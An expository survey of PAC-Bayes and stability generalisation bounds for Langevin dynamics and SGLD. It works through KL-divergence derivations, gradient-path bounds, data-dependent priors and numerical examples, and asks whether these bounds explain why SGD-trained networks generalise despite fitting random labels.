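# PAC-Bayes generalisation bounds for Langevin dynamics, and whether they explain why SGD generalises

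## Generalisation, PAC-Bayes bounds and Langevin dynamics

PAC-Bayes bounds are theorems that limit how much worse a randomly drawn predictor can do on new data than on its training data. The limit depends on how far training has moved the distribution from which the predictor is drawn. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", and "Bayes" refers to the prior and posterior distributions borrowed from Bayesian statistics. John Shawe-Taylor, Robert Williamson and David McAllester proved the first such bounds in the late 1990s.

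Langevin dynamics comes from physics, where Paul Langevin described the motion of a particle under a steady force and random collisions in 1908. In machine learning, the particle corresponds to a neural network's weights (the adjustable numbers that determine which function it computes), the force to the gradient that lowers the training loss, and the collisions to Gaussian noise. The noise makes the final weights a random draw from a distribution, which is the setting PAC-Bayes theory covers.

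Engineers usually train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which closely resembles Langevin dynamics without the added noise. There is no settled explanation of why these networks do well on new data. A bound for Langevin dynamics could explain part of this if the two methods are similar enough and the bound is still small at noise levels where networks learn.

### The gap, and the puzzle of random labels

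A training sample S consists of n labelled examples drawn independently from an unknown distribution. A classifier with weights θ has training error Ê(θ), the fraction of S that it misclassifies. Its true error E(θ) is the probability that it misclassifies a new example from the same distribution, which researchers estimate on a test set. Both are called 0-1 errors because a wrong label scores 1 and a right one scores 0. The generalisation gap is Δ(θ) = E(θ) − Ê(θ).

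Training minimises a smooth substitute for Ê, because a tiny change in the weights usually changes no label, so the gradient of Ê is zero almost everywhere and can't guide the weights. The substitute is the training loss L(θ), an average over the examples of a quantity such as −ln(probability that the network gives to the correct label). L and Ê can differ considerably. For example, a two-class network that gives the correct label a probability of 51% every time has Ê = 0 and L of about 0.67. The guarantee in the bounds for Langevin dynamics concerns E and Ê, although L determines how the weights move.

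The classical explanation of a small gap is that the model class, meaning all the functions that some setting of the weights can produce, is too limited to fit arbitrary labels, so a good fit to the training data is evidence of a real pattern. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether this could explain the small gap in neural networks. They trained standard image classifiers once on the true labels and once on random labels, using the same architecture, optimiser and optimiser settings.

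The networks fitted the random labels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, an Inception-type network with about 1.65 million weights reached 100% training accuracy with both true and random labels. Its test accuracy was 85.75% with true labels and 9.78% with random ones, where guessing gives 10%. A larger network reached 95.2% training accuracy on a million ImageNet images with random labels from 1,000 categories. Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting true ones. The usual safeguards against overfitting did not account for the good result on true labels, since the network reached 85.75% without data augmentation or weight decay and only 89.05% with both.

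A quantity that depends only on the architecture has the same value in both runs. Any valid bound built from it must be at least 0.9, the gap with random labels, so it can't guarantee a smaller gap for the true labels. The same objection applies to uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change an algorithm's output. It is a worst case over all datasets, so it doesn't depend on the actual labels either.

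The experiment does not contradict the classical theorems. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that a guarantee covering every possible data distribution requires a simple model class, but a network without that guarantee may still do well on the actual distribution. They also show that if a fraction q of labels is unpredictable noise, a predictor with zero training error has a gap of at least q, so no valid bound on its gap can be below q. They conclude that bounds for such predictors are vacuous, which seems too strong when q is small, since a bound of 0.05 is still informative. But they are right on their main point, that an explanation has to draw on something besides the size of the class, such as the data or the training algorithm. Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2026), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms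 in the Interpolation Regime*, still describe the underlying mechanisms as not completely understood.

### The PAC-Bayes theorem

If the weights θ are fixed before looking at the sample, Ê(θ) is an average of n independent terms with mean E(θ). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on such averages, then bounds the gap by Δ(θ) ≤ √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01 the bound is 0.015, which is why a held-out test set gives a good estimate of E(θ).

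Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly to trained weights, because training chooses them using the sample. *An Introduction to PAC-Bayes* (Foong, Burt and Antorán, 2021) explains that the inequality shows the gap is small with high probability for each predictor separately, whereas training requires that, with high probability, the gap is small for every predictor simultaneously.

If there are only M possible predictors, adding up their M failure probabilities gives such a guarantee, with ln(M/δ) in place of ln(1/δ). For networks, M is so large that the guarantee is useless. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) gives the example of a small two-layer network trained on 10,000 images, with 1,000,100 weights that can each be only +1 or −1. Then ln M is about 693,000 and the formula bounds the error by about 5.9 (Alquier prints 13.58). An error rate cannot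 exceed 1, so the bound is true but gives no information. Researchers call a bound vacuous if it guarantees nothing better than guessing, such as a bound of 0.5 or more in a balanced two-class problem. With a million images, this bound would still be about 0.59.

PAC-Bayes theory replaces ln M with a quantity that can be much smaller. It involves two distributions over weights. The prior π is a reference distribution chosen without looking at the sample. The posterior ρ is the distribution that training produces, and it need not come from Bayes' rule. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart they are:

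KL(ρ, π) = average over θ drawn from ρ of ln(ρ(θ)/π(θ)).

It is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as ρ concentrates where π puts little mass. In its usual short form the theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, for all posteriors ρ at once,

average over ρ of Δ(θ) ≤ √((KL(ρ, π) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

If the prior is uniform over M predictors and the posterior puts all its mass on one of them, the KL divergence is ln M and the PAC-Bayes bound reduces to the older result.

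The proof has three ingredients. Pick a number λ > 0 before seeing the data, and define

A(S) = average over θ drawn from π of exp(λΔ(θ)).

By Hoeffding's inequality, for fixed θ, the average of exp(λΔ(θ)) over possible samples is at most exp(λ²/(8n)). Since π does not depend on the sample, we can average over θ and over samples in either order, so the average of A(S) over samples is also at most exp(λ²/(8n)).

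Next comes Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative random quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ,

A(S) ≤ exp(λ²/(8n))/δ.

The last ingredient, the change of measure, carries this statement from the prior to the posterior. Rewrite the average over π as an average over ρ with weights π(θ)/ρ(θ), then take logarithms. The logarithm is concave, so for any ρ

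λ × (average over ρ of Δ(θ)) ≤ KL(ρ, π) + ln A(S).

Putting the two together and dividing by λ gives

average over ρ of Δ(θ) ≤ λ/(8n) + (KL(ρ, π) + ln(1/δ))/λ.

The posterior enters the proof only at the change of measure, after the step that uses Markov's inequality to identify good samples. On any good sample, the bound therefore holds for all posteriors at once, including those that training produces from that sample.

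The best λ is √(8n(KL(ρ, π) + ln(1/δ))), and substituting it produces the square-root form. Strictly, this substitution is not allowed, because λ had to be fixed beforehand and the best λ depends on the data through the KL. If the KL is known in advance not to exceed some number K, λ can be chosen for K, and the square-root form then holds with K in place of the KL. Otherwise, ln(1/δ) must be replaced by ln(2√n/δ). This version follows from a 2004 theorem of Andreas Maurer. For n = 60,000 and δ = 0.01, the replacement increases the term from 4.6 to 10.8, which is minor compared with KL values in the hundreds or thousands.

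For n = 60,000, the size of the MNIST training set of handwritten digits, and δ = 0.01, a KL of 600 bounds the gap between training and true error by √(604.6/120,000), or about 0.07. A posterior with 2% training error then has a true error below about 9%. A KL of 30,000 gives a bound of about 0.5, which is too large to be useful in a two-class problem. The bound depends mainly on the ratio of the KL to n, which is 0.01 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

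Maurer's theorem is itself sharper than the square root when training errors are small. Write q for the average of Ê over ρ and p for the average of E, and define the "small kl", the divergence between two coins with those probabilities of heads:

kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, again for all posteriors at once,

kl(q, p) ≤ (KL(ρ, π) + ln(2√n/δ))/n.

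To use it, one computes q and finds the largest p that satisfies the inequality. The square-root bound follows from it but is weaker, since kl(q, p) is never less than 2(p − q)². When q is near 0, the kl bound is much tighter, because the limit on p shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. In the example with a KL of 600, a training error of 2% now gives a true error below about 4.7%, and a training error of zero gives about 1%. Even the KL of 30,000 gives 39% at zero training error, which is barely non-vacuous for a two-class problem.

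Both forms concern the average error of the posterior, while an engineer normally trains one network and uses it. A single-draw version covers that case. The change of measure, before taking logarithms, shows that A(S) is at least the average over ρ of exp(λΔ(θ) − ln(ρ(θ)/π(θ))). Applying Markov's inequality to this exponential, with the sample and the draw both random, gives

Δ(θ) ≤ λ/(8n) + (ln(ρ(θ)/π(θ)) + ln(1/δ))/λ

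with probability at least 1 − δ over the two together. The log ratio at the drawn point replaces its average, and the guarantee now applies to one training procedure, fixed in advance, and no longer to every posterior at once. Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*, get back to a square root by putting the largest possible value of the log ratio in its place. That value can be much greater than the KL.

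### Why the algorithm has to be random

If training is deterministic and starts from fixed weights, a given sample always leads to the same final weights, so the posterior puts all its mass on a single point. If the prior gives that point positive probability, the KL is minus the logarithm of that probability, which is finite. But the natural priors for a network with real-valued weights are continuous, such as a Gaussian, and give every point probability zero. The posterior then has no density with respect to the prior, so the KL is infinite and the bound is vacuous.

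Gaussian distributions show how quickly things go wrong on the way there. Let the prior be Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ for each of d weights, and let the posterior be Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s. Then

KL = |m|²/(2σ²) + (d/2)(s²/σ² + ln(σ²/s²) − 1).

The logarithm grows without limit as s shrinks. Once s is well below σ, each further halving adds about 0.69 per weight, or 690,000 for a network with a million weights. In the MNIST-sized example, 30,000 was already enough to make the square-root bound useless. Even s = 0.9σ adds about 10,000 for the same million weights.

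Noise in the weights therefore keeps the bound finite, and more noise makes it smaller, though too much spoils the fit to the training data. The Gaussian calculation overstates the problem because it adds the same amount of noise to every weight. The KL can be far smaller if the posterior is as broad as the prior along directions that hardly affect the loss and narrow only where precision matters. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this kind of flexibility to compute the first non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for deep networks.

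A random starting point also gives an otherwise deterministic algorithm a distribution over final weights. But training can bring nearby starting points closer together, which raises the density of that distribution, and the algorithm does not limit this increase. Langevin dynamics, by contrast, adds fresh noise throughout training.

### SGD, SGLD and the Langevin equation

The three training processes differ in where their randomness comes from:

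| Process | Change in the weights | Randomness during training |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η gₖ | choice of batch |
| Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) | θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η gₖ + √(2η/β) ξₖ | choice of batch, plus Gaussian noise |
| Langevin dynamics | dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(2/β) dW | Gaussian noise |

Here η is the step size, gₖ is the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of examples, and ξₖ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, drawn anew at each step. In the Langevin equation, ∇L is the gradient of the full training loss, time is continuous, and W is Brownian motion, whose change over a short time dt is Gaussian with variance dt in every direction. β is the inverse temperature. The noise shrinks as β grows, and infinite β gives plain gradient descent.

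The rows connect in the limit of small step size η. If one SGLD step takes η units of time, one unit contains 1/η steps. Each step adds Gaussian noise of variance 2η/β per weight, which adds up to 2/β over one unit of time whatever the step size, exactly as in the Langevin equation. The noise from the choice of batch has variance of order η² per step, so over the same time it adds up to order η, which vanishes as the steps shrink. In that limit SGLD becomes Langevin dynamics, while SGD becomes gradient descent with no noise. This limit doesn't show whether batch noise at realistic step sizes can substitute for Gaussian noise.

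With β = 60,000 and η = 0.01, the noise added to each weight at each step has a standard deviation of about 0.0006. Over 10,000 steps with no gradient, the accumulated noise would have a standard deviation of about 0.06.

Real algorithms take finite steps, and Maurer and colleagues note that the discretised process settles near a slightly different distribution from the continuous process. A Metropolis correction, which accepts or rejects each proposed step by a random rule, removes the discrepancy but requires extra computation.

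### Temperature and the Gibbs posterior

A distribution is stationary for a training process if weights drawn from it still follow it after further training. Mixing is the gradual approach to such a distribution from some other starting point. In Langevin dynamics, the gradient carries probability downhill at a rate −p∇L, where p is the current density of the weights, and the noise spreads it from denser regions to sparser ones at a rate −(1/β)∇p. The two flows cancel everywhere when p is proportional to exp(−βL(θ)), so this distribution is stationary.

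This density needs a finite total, and without some constraint it generally has none, because the weights can wander off to infinity while the loss stays bounded. Harel and colleagues treat two remedies. One is to confine the weights to a box and reflect them at its walls. The other is to add weight decay, a weak pull towards zero:

dθ = −∇L(θ) dt − θ/(βσ²) dt + √(2/β) dW.

The stationary density is then proportional to π(θ) exp(−βL(θ)), where π is the Gaussian prior with standard deviation σ. With the box, π is uniform on it. In either case this is the Gibbs posterior, the prior reweighted to make low-loss weights exponentially more likely. At β = 0 it equals the prior, and as β grows it concentrates on the weights with the lowest loss.

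Alquier shows that if training and the bound use the same bounded loss, the posterior that minimises the λ form of the bound is the Gibbs posterior with β = λ. For classifiers the two losses usually differ, since L is a smooth substitute for the 0-1 error. The theorem still applies, because it holds for any posterior, but the Gibbs posterior for L no longer minimises the bound.

When the loss is a negative log-likelihood, the Gibbs posterior at β = n is the ordinary Bayesian posterior. Here L(θ) is minus the average of ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) over the n examples, where xᵢ is an input and yᵢ its label. Since L is an average, exp(−nL(θ)) is the product of the n probabilities p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ), which is the likelihood of the training labels. The Gibbs posterior is then proportional to prior times likelihood, as in Bayes' rule. Harel and colleagues observe that people who sample from Bayesian neural networks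 commonly use β of this order. Any other β gives each example the weight of β/n examples, so β = 10n gives the same posterior as repeating every example ten times.

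## Bounds that add up gradients along the training path

The Gibbs posterior describes Langevin dynamics after mixing, but engineers usually stop training a network without knowing whether the dynamics have mixed. Path bounds don't require mixing. They start with weights drawn from the prior, where the KL divergence is zero, and add up upper bounds on how much each training step can contribute to it. The total is a sum of squared gradient norms over the course of training.

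Mou, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization Bounds of SGLD for Non-convex Learning*, proved the bounds that much of the later work in this family is meant to improve. They hoped such bounds would explain the random-label experiment. Random labels take longer to fit than true ones, so a bound that grows with training time could be small for true labels and large for random ones.

### How fast the KL divergence can grow

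Let the prior π be Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ for each weight. Draw the starting weights from it and run Langevin dynamics with weight decay λ:

dθ = −∇L(θ) dt − λθ dt + √(2/β) dW.

Write ρₜ for the density of the weights at time t. With weight decay included, the flow of probability is

J = −ρₜ∇L − λρₜθ − (1/β)∇ρₜ.

The density at a point rises when more probability flows in than out, so ∂ρₜ/∂t = −∇·J. This is the Fokker–Planck equation.

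For the Gaussian prior, ∇ln π = −θ/σ². Mou and colleagues choose λ = 1/(βσ²), which makes the weight-decay term equal to (1/β)ρₜ∇ln π. The flow then simplifies to

J = −ρₜ(∇L + u/β), where u = ∇ln(ρₜ/π).

The vector u is zero everywhere if the posterior and the prior coincide. Differentiating KL(ρₜ, π) with respect to time and integrating by parts gives

dKL/dt = −(average of ∇L·u) − (1/β)(average of |u|²),

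with both averages taken over ρₜ. The term in |u|² is never positive, because noise and weight decay together pull the weights back towards the prior. The loss gradient can push the other way. For any two vectors, −∇L·u ≤ (β/2)|∇L|² + |u|²/(2β), so

dKL/dt ≤ (β/2)(average of |∇L|²) − (1/(2β))(average of |u|²).

To turn this into a statement about the KL alone, the proof needs to know that |u|² is large whenever the KL is large. The logarithmic Sobolev inequality provides this. For a Gaussian π, in the form that Mou and colleagues use, it states that

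KL(ρ, π) ≤ σ² × (average over ρ of |∇ln(ρ/π)|²).

In words, a distribution can be far from the Gaussian only if the ratio of the two densities changes steeply somewhere the distribution puts its mass. This isn't true of every reference distribution. If π had two separate bumps, ρ could put 90% of its mass on one and 10% on the other. The ratio would then be nearly flat on each bump, although the KL would be well above zero. A Gaussian has a single bump, and its constant σ² doesn't depend on the number of weights.

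Substituting the inequality gives dKL/dt ≤ (β/2)(average of |∇L|²) − (λ/2)KL, and solving this from a KL of zero at the start gives

KL(ρ_T, π) ≤ (β/2) ∫₀ᵀ exp(−λ(T − t)/2) (average of |∇L(θₜ)|²) dt.

Each moment of training adds its squared gradient norm, multiplied by half the inverse temperature. This contribution fades as training continues, so the large gradients at the start contribute little after a long run.

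The choice of λ keeps the number of weights out of the formula. Without weight decay, the vector −θ/(βσ²) would remain alongside ∇L. If the weights kept their initial spread, this vector's squared norm would add about 1 per weight to the long-run KL.

To get a bound on the gap, Mou and colleagues put the KL into a PAC-Bayes theorem:

gap ≤ s √(KL/n + (ln(1/δ) + ln ln M)/n).

Here M is an upper limit on the KL, and s measures how widely the loss can vary, with s = 1/2 for the 0-1 error. The gap is an average over the training noise, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ over training samples.

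They also prove a version for SGLD with finite steps, which replaces the integral with a sum over steps, β/2 with β, and the full gradient with the batch gradient. The step size only has to satisfy the mild condition ηλ < 0.5. Without weight decay, they let the variance of the prior grow during training as the noise accumulates, so old gradients fade more slowly. With a constant step size, a gradient from a tenth of the way through the run keeps more than half its original weight.

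### What the formula gives

Take n = β = 60,000 and σ² = 1/256, a usual starting variance for the weights of a layer with 256 inputs. The weight decay is then λ ≈ 0.0043. Suppose the squared gradient norm stays at 0.01. In the long run the integral approaches 0.01 × 2/λ ≈ 4.7, so the KL is at most about 141,000. The bound on the gap is then ½√(141,000/60,000) ≈ 0.77, which is vacuous for two classes and nearly vacuous for ten. With a gradient norm of 1, the KL bound is 14 million and the bound on the gap is 7.7.

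The formula omits a constant that the underlying theorem does not specify. With the square-root theorem for bounded losses, a KL of 141,000 gives a bound of 1.08. However, the logarithmic Sobolev inequality also holds with σ²/2 in place of σ², which halves the long-run KL and brings the figure back to 0.77.

The bound is much smaller for short runs. When T is far below 1/λ, which is about 234 units of time here, the fading has little effect and the bound is close to √(βT|∇L|²/(8n)). With a squared gradient norm of 0.01, the bound is 0.035 after 100 steps of size 0.01, 0.11 after 1,000 and 0.35 after 10,000.

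But fast training alone does not make the sum small. In gradient descent without noise, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared gradient norm, so the integral of |∇L|² equals the total drop in the loss, however quickly it happens. A ten-class network that starts with uniform predictions has a loss of about ln 10 ≈ 2.3. If training brings this close to zero, the integral is about 2.3, and the bound at β = n is about 0.54 before any fading. Noise usually makes the integral larger, since the gradient also has to reverse the increases in loss that the noise causes. At β = n/10 the same drop in loss would give 0.17, if training could still achieve it with that much noise.

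Apart from the gradients, the bound depends on β and n only through their ratio. If β grows in proportion to n, as in ordinary Bayesian sampling, more data does not shrink the bound.

### Why noise helps: the fence-sitting picture

Mou and colleagues prove another bound by a different route, uniform stability. They compare two runs on samples that differ in a single example. Let G be the largest possible distance between the gradients of two examples at the same weights. Since ∇L is an average over n examples, the gradients in the two runs differ by at most G/n at any given point. The proof tracks the squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions of weights, which is 0 if they coincide and 1 if they don't overlap. This distance grows by at most βG²/(8n²) per unit of time, so for a loss between 0 and 1

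average gap ≤ G√(βT)/(√2 n).

The bound falls as 1/n at fixed β, where the PAC-Bayes version falls as 1/√n. It also holds only on average over training samples.

The same argument fails for gradient descent without noise because of what the paper calls "fence-sitting". Suppose the loss surface has two valleys separated by a ridge, and the weights pass close to the ridge during training. Replacing one training example shifts the ridge slightly, which can put the weights on its other side. The runs with and without the replacement then end in different valleys, with very different weights.

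Noise turns this jump into a small change in probability. If accumulated noise has spread the weights around the ridge with a standard deviation of 0.06, and replacing an example moves the ridge by 0.00001, the probability of ending in the left valley changes by less than 0.0001. The two runs may still end far apart, but the distributions of their final weights are almost the same, and the generalisation gap depends only on those distributions.

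Random batches also make SGD random, but this randomness isn't smooth enough to blur the ridge in every direction. Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Yoram Singer's 2015 stability result for SGD on non-convex losses required step sizes that shrink in proportion to 1/k at step k, which keeps the weights from moving far from the ridge.

For SGLD with one example per step, the stability bound requires a step size of η ≤ ln 2/(βG²), which is about 0.00001 at β = 60,000 and G = 1. Each step above this limit adds 2/n to the bound, because the step uses the replaced example with probability 1/n and the proof then uses the worst case. At ordinary step sizes, the bound therefore reaches 1 after n/2 steps, or half a pass through the data.

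This bound also doesn't explain random labels as hoped. G is a worst case over all examples, including mislabelled ones, so it's the same for true and random labels, and only the training time can differ. Suppose noisy training fits random labels for ten classes in time T, so the bound at T is at least 0.9. If true labels take a third of that time, their bound is still at least 0.9/√3 ≈ 0.52. Zhang and colleagues found that the two training times differ by only a small constant factor, so the explanation must also use the measured gradients.

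### Priors that forecast the gradient

If the prior is fixed during training, the bound grows with everything the network learns, including what it would have learned from any similar sample. In *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates*, Negrea, Haghifam and colleagues (2019) avoid most of this growth by letting the prior use part of the training data.

The sharpest version holds out one randomly chosen example and builds the prior from the other n − 1. The prior is the distribution of weights from an imitation of the training run that uses the same batches and noise level, but replaces the held-out example's gradient with the average gradient of the other examples. The held-out example is independent of this prior, so it serves as a fresh sample of size one. Averaging over which example is held out gives a bound on the ordinary generalisation gap.

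Given the same current weights, the real run and its imitation both take a Gaussian step with variance 2η/β in each direction. Their means differ by ηξ, where ξ is the error in the gradient forecast, so the KL between the two steps is βη|ξ|²/4. (The paper's main text prints half of this, but its worked example is correct.) Adding up the steps gives the KL between the two complete training paths, which is at least as large as the KL between the final weights because the final weights are part of the path.

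If every step uses the full gradient, the held-out example contributes only 1/n of it, and ξ is about 1/n times the distance between that example's gradient and the average. For the 0-1 error this leads to

average gap ≤ about (1/n) √((β/8) Σ ηV),

where V is the variance of the gradients across examples, meaning their average squared distance from the mean gradient. An example whose gradient agrees with the rest costs nothing, however large the gradient is. In SGLD with batches of size b, the forecast is perfect at every step whose batch leaves out the held-out example, which is all but a fraction b/n of them. The resulting rate is the smaller of √((β/(bn)) Ση) and (1/n)Σ√(βη). It needs no limit on the step size and no smoothness of the loss.

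Negrea and colleagues measured squared forecast errors between 100 and 10,000 times smaller than the squared gradient norms during training on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. In simulations on MNIST, their bound stayed non-vacuous for many more epochs than the bound of Mou and colleagues.

The networks in these experiments did learn. A convolutional network reached 1.81% training error and 2.03% test error on MNIST, and one on CIFAR-10 reached 6.9% and 29.9%. The inverse temperature β rose during training, up to 55,000 for the convolutional networks, close to the number of examples. Lowering β adds noise, which made the bound smaller but the fit worse. On MNIST, lowering the maximum β by a factor of eleven raised the training error from 3.21% to 5.18% early in training, while the measured gap fell from 0.9% to 0.16%.

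Li, Luo and Qiao (2019), in *On Generalization Error Bounds of Noisy Gradient Methods for Non-Convex Learning*, also reach a 1/n rate with measured gradients. Their prior is the distribution of final weights when an example with zero gradient takes the place of one real example, averaged over all samples that the data distribution could produce. Nobody can compute this prior, but the proof only needs its KL from the posterior. For training with the full gradient and a loss between 0 and 1, the result in the notation used here is

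average gap ≤ (1/n) √(2β Σ ηM),

where M is now the average squared norm of the gradients of single examples. This is at least four times as large as the variance formula above, because M is never smaller than V. The version for SGLD requires η ≤ 1/(100βG²), with G the largest gradient norm of any example, or about 0.0000002 for β = 60,000 and G = 1. Li and colleagues offer ways to relax this. One is to clip large gradients. Another allows steps a hundred times larger but increases the constant in front about tenfold.

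They also ran the random-label test, training a small network on 10,000 MNIST images with the full gradient and Gaussian noise after replacing some of the labels with random ones. Replacing more labels increased both the measured gap and the bound, and the two sets of curves had similar shapes. With true labels, the gradients shrank late in training, so the bound almost stopped growing.

The bound was nevertheless well above the measured gap. Li and colleagues used a small dataset and little noise because more noise made random labels very slow to fit. The bound was non-vacuous on all 60,000 images with true labels, but they stopped that run at 90% training accuracy. They point out that vacuous bounds are hard to avoid with random labels and ten classes, because the true gap is 0.9 and a bound twice as large is already above 1.

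### Discrete and continuous priors

In *Generalization Bounds for Gradient Methods via Discrete and Continuous Prior*, Luo, Luo and Li (2022) use a random half of the sample for the prior and obtain a guarantee that holds with high probability instead of on average. They start from a theorem by Olivier Catoni, whose bound multiplies the training error by a constant somewhat above 1 but adds a term proportional to KL/n rather than its square root.

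For Langevin dynamics with the full gradient, the prior is built by predicting each gradient from half of the data. The average gradient over that half differs from the average over all the examples by a squared error of order 1/n. Dividing the KL by the number of remaining examples contributes another factor of 1/n, so the main term is of order βT/n² times the largest squared gradient norm of any example. SGLD with batches of size b has an additional term of order βT/(bn), which dominates unless the batches are very large.

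The same paper extends the idea to training without Gaussian noise. To avoid the infinite KL of a deterministic algorithm, Luo and colleagues use "floored" gradient descent, which rounds part of each step to a grid of spacing ε. The prior follows the gradient of its half of the data and adds a random whole number of grid steps to each weight. The actual step has positive probability under this prior, so the KL is finite. Each step adds about ln(dT) × (η²/ε²) × |g|² to the KL, where d is the number of weights, T here is the number of steps, and g is the difference between the full gradient and the gradient on the prior's data.

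This method gave the smallest bounds in the family. For a convolutional network with 1.4 million weights on MNIST, the bound on the test error was 0.026 and the measured test error was 0.011. For a network with about 18 million weights on CIFAR-10, where the prior used a fifth of the data and the algorithm used batches, the bound was 0.198 and the test error was 0.18. Luo and colleagues cite 0.11 for MNIST and 0.23 for CIFAR-10 as the best earlier bounds. Their bounds also differed between datasets with different shares of random labels.

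These numbers need care, because floored gradient descent treats the two parts of the data differently. It uses the prior's examples in full, but the others affect a weight only if the rounded part of the step is not zero. With the MNIST settings, this requires a gradient difference of at least 1 for that weight. If differences that large are rare, the network learns almost entirely from the prior's half, and the error on the other half is close to an ordinary test error. The bound would then be little more than a held-out estimate.

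Luo and colleagues raise this possibility and answer that the error on the remaining examples was close to the training error and well below the test error. Their reported results on CIFAR-10 support this. The bound of 0.198 includes the error on the remaining examples multiplied by about 2.3, so that error is at most 0.086, less than half the test error. On MNIST the same calculation gives an upper limit of 0.013, slightly above the test error, so it doesn't show whether the error on the remaining examples was below the test error.

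None of these figures is for Langevin dynamics, and the paper lists ordinary gradient descent and SGD as open problems.

The table compares the bounds for the final weights in one invented example, which uses full-gradient training with n = β = 60,000 and 10,000 steps of size 0.01. The squared gradient norm is 0.01 for the full gradient and 1 for each individual training example.

| Bound | What it adds up | Holds | Value in the example |
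|---|---|---|---|
| Mou and colleagues, PAC-Bayes | squared norm of the full gradient | with high probability over samples | 0.35 |
| Mou and colleagues, stability | largest difference between two examples' gradients | on average over samples | 0.058 |
| Negrea and colleagues | variance of the gradients across examples | on average over samples | 0.014 |
| Li and colleagues | average squared norm of single-example gradients | on average over samples | 0.058 |
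| Luo and colleagues, Langevin version | largest squared norm of a single-example gradient | with probability 0.98 | 0.054, plus about 1.9 times the training error |

The lower four values are small because they shrink faster as n grows, but they depend on the gradients of single examples, which can be far larger than the full gradient. If the squared norm of these single-example gradients were 100 instead of 1, the stability, Negrea and Li bounds would increase tenfold, and the term from Luo would increase a hundredfold, to 5.4.

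### One bound for the whole path

A bound for the final weights assumes that the length of training is fixed in advance. If an engineer instead stops when the loss looks good, the stopping time depends on the data and the guarantee no longer strictly applies. *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory* (Dupuis, Viallard and colleagues, 2024) covers this case by bounding the largest generalisation gap anywhere along the training path.

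They treat the entire path as the random object, so that the prior and the posterior are distributions over paths. Girsanov's theorem, a standard result on random processes, gives the KL between two such distributions if the processes have the same noise and differ only in their deterministic part, the drift:

KL = (β/4) ∫₀ᵀ (average of |difference between the drifts|²) dt.

This is the continuous-time form of the step-by-step sum that Negrea and colleagues use. If the prior is Brownian motion from the same starting point, the difference in drift is ∇L, and the KL is β/4 times the integral of the squared gradient norm. Dupuis and colleagues also consider a prior that follows the gradient of the true loss. Nobody can compute this prior, but it should stay close to the real run when n is large.

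The proof also has to control the gap at all points of the path simultaneously, so it uses the path's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the predictors along the path can match random signs. The resulting bound on the largest gap is of order √((β/n) ∫ |∇L|² dt), the same as the PAC-Bayes bound of Mou and colleagues without the fading. It holds with high probability over samples and on average over the training noise. The proof assumes a smooth, bounded loss with bounded gradients.

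An alternative bound for training with the full gradient is of order 1/√n + βTG²/n, where G is the limit on the gradient norm. It is better when βT is small compared with n. At β = n, it is of order 1 once TG² reaches 1, which takes only 100 steps of size 0.01 if G = 1.

The bounds of Li and colleagues also apply to more than the final weights, and they keep the 1/n rate. Since their KL divergence is between distributions over complete paths, the bounds hold for any output computed from the path by a fixed rule, such as the average of the weights or the point with the lowest training loss. Unlike the bound of Dupuis and colleagues, they don't cover the worst point on the path.

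### Why the sum comes after the training

These formulas use the gradients encountered during training, so the bounds can only be computed after training has been run. One run is not enough, because the formulas also average over the noise. Negrea and colleagues used 10 simulations for the outer average of their bound, each with 10 more for the inner one, and 100 simulations for the bound of Mou and colleagues. The bounds that hold on average over samples would strictly require new training sets as well. Replacing the measured gradients with a worst-case limit G would make the bound computable in advance, but G does not depend on the labels, and for deep networks it can be very large or infinite.

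Bounds that use measured gradients do distinguish learning from memorising. Suppose noisy training reaches zero error on random labels for ten classes. The gap is then 0.9, so by the variance bound the sum ΣηV along the path must be at least about 6.5n²/β, which is 390,000 at n = β = 60,000. If a run on true labels accumulates a hundredth of this, its gap is at most 0.09 on average. Memorising random labels therefore requires long training or gradients that differ strongly between examples.

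The formulas take the gradients as given, so they don't explain why examples with true labels produce gradients that agree and soon shrink, which depends on the data and the network. The sums also keep growing during training, even after the measured generalisation gap has stopped changing, unless weight decay shrinks the contribution of old gradients. This is why other researchers have looked for bounds that don't depend on training time. Every KL computed here for Langevin dynamics also has a factor β, so it becomes infinite as the added noise goes to zero. Bounds for SGD itself therefore need another source of noise, such as noise added only in the proof.

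## Bounds that hold at any training time

With weight decay, the path bounds eventually stop growing, but at a high level. If the weights start with a given spread σ and the gradients have constant size, the long-run bound of Mou and colleagues is proportional to β. The Gibbs posterior is a fixed distribution, so its KL divergence from the prior doesn't depend on training time.

### Waiting for mixing

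One remedy is to wait until the dynamics have mixed and then apply a bound for the Gibbs posterior, as Maxim Raginsky, Alexander Rakhlin and Matus Telgarsky did in 2017. According to Harel and colleagues, they bound the generalisation gap of the Gibbs posterior through uniform stability, and the distance between the current distribution of the weights and the Gibbs posterior through the spectral gap. The spectral gap is the rate at which the slowest-decaying difference between the two distributions disappears. It can shrink exponentially as the number of weights grows, so the guarantee may apply only after an exponentially long time.

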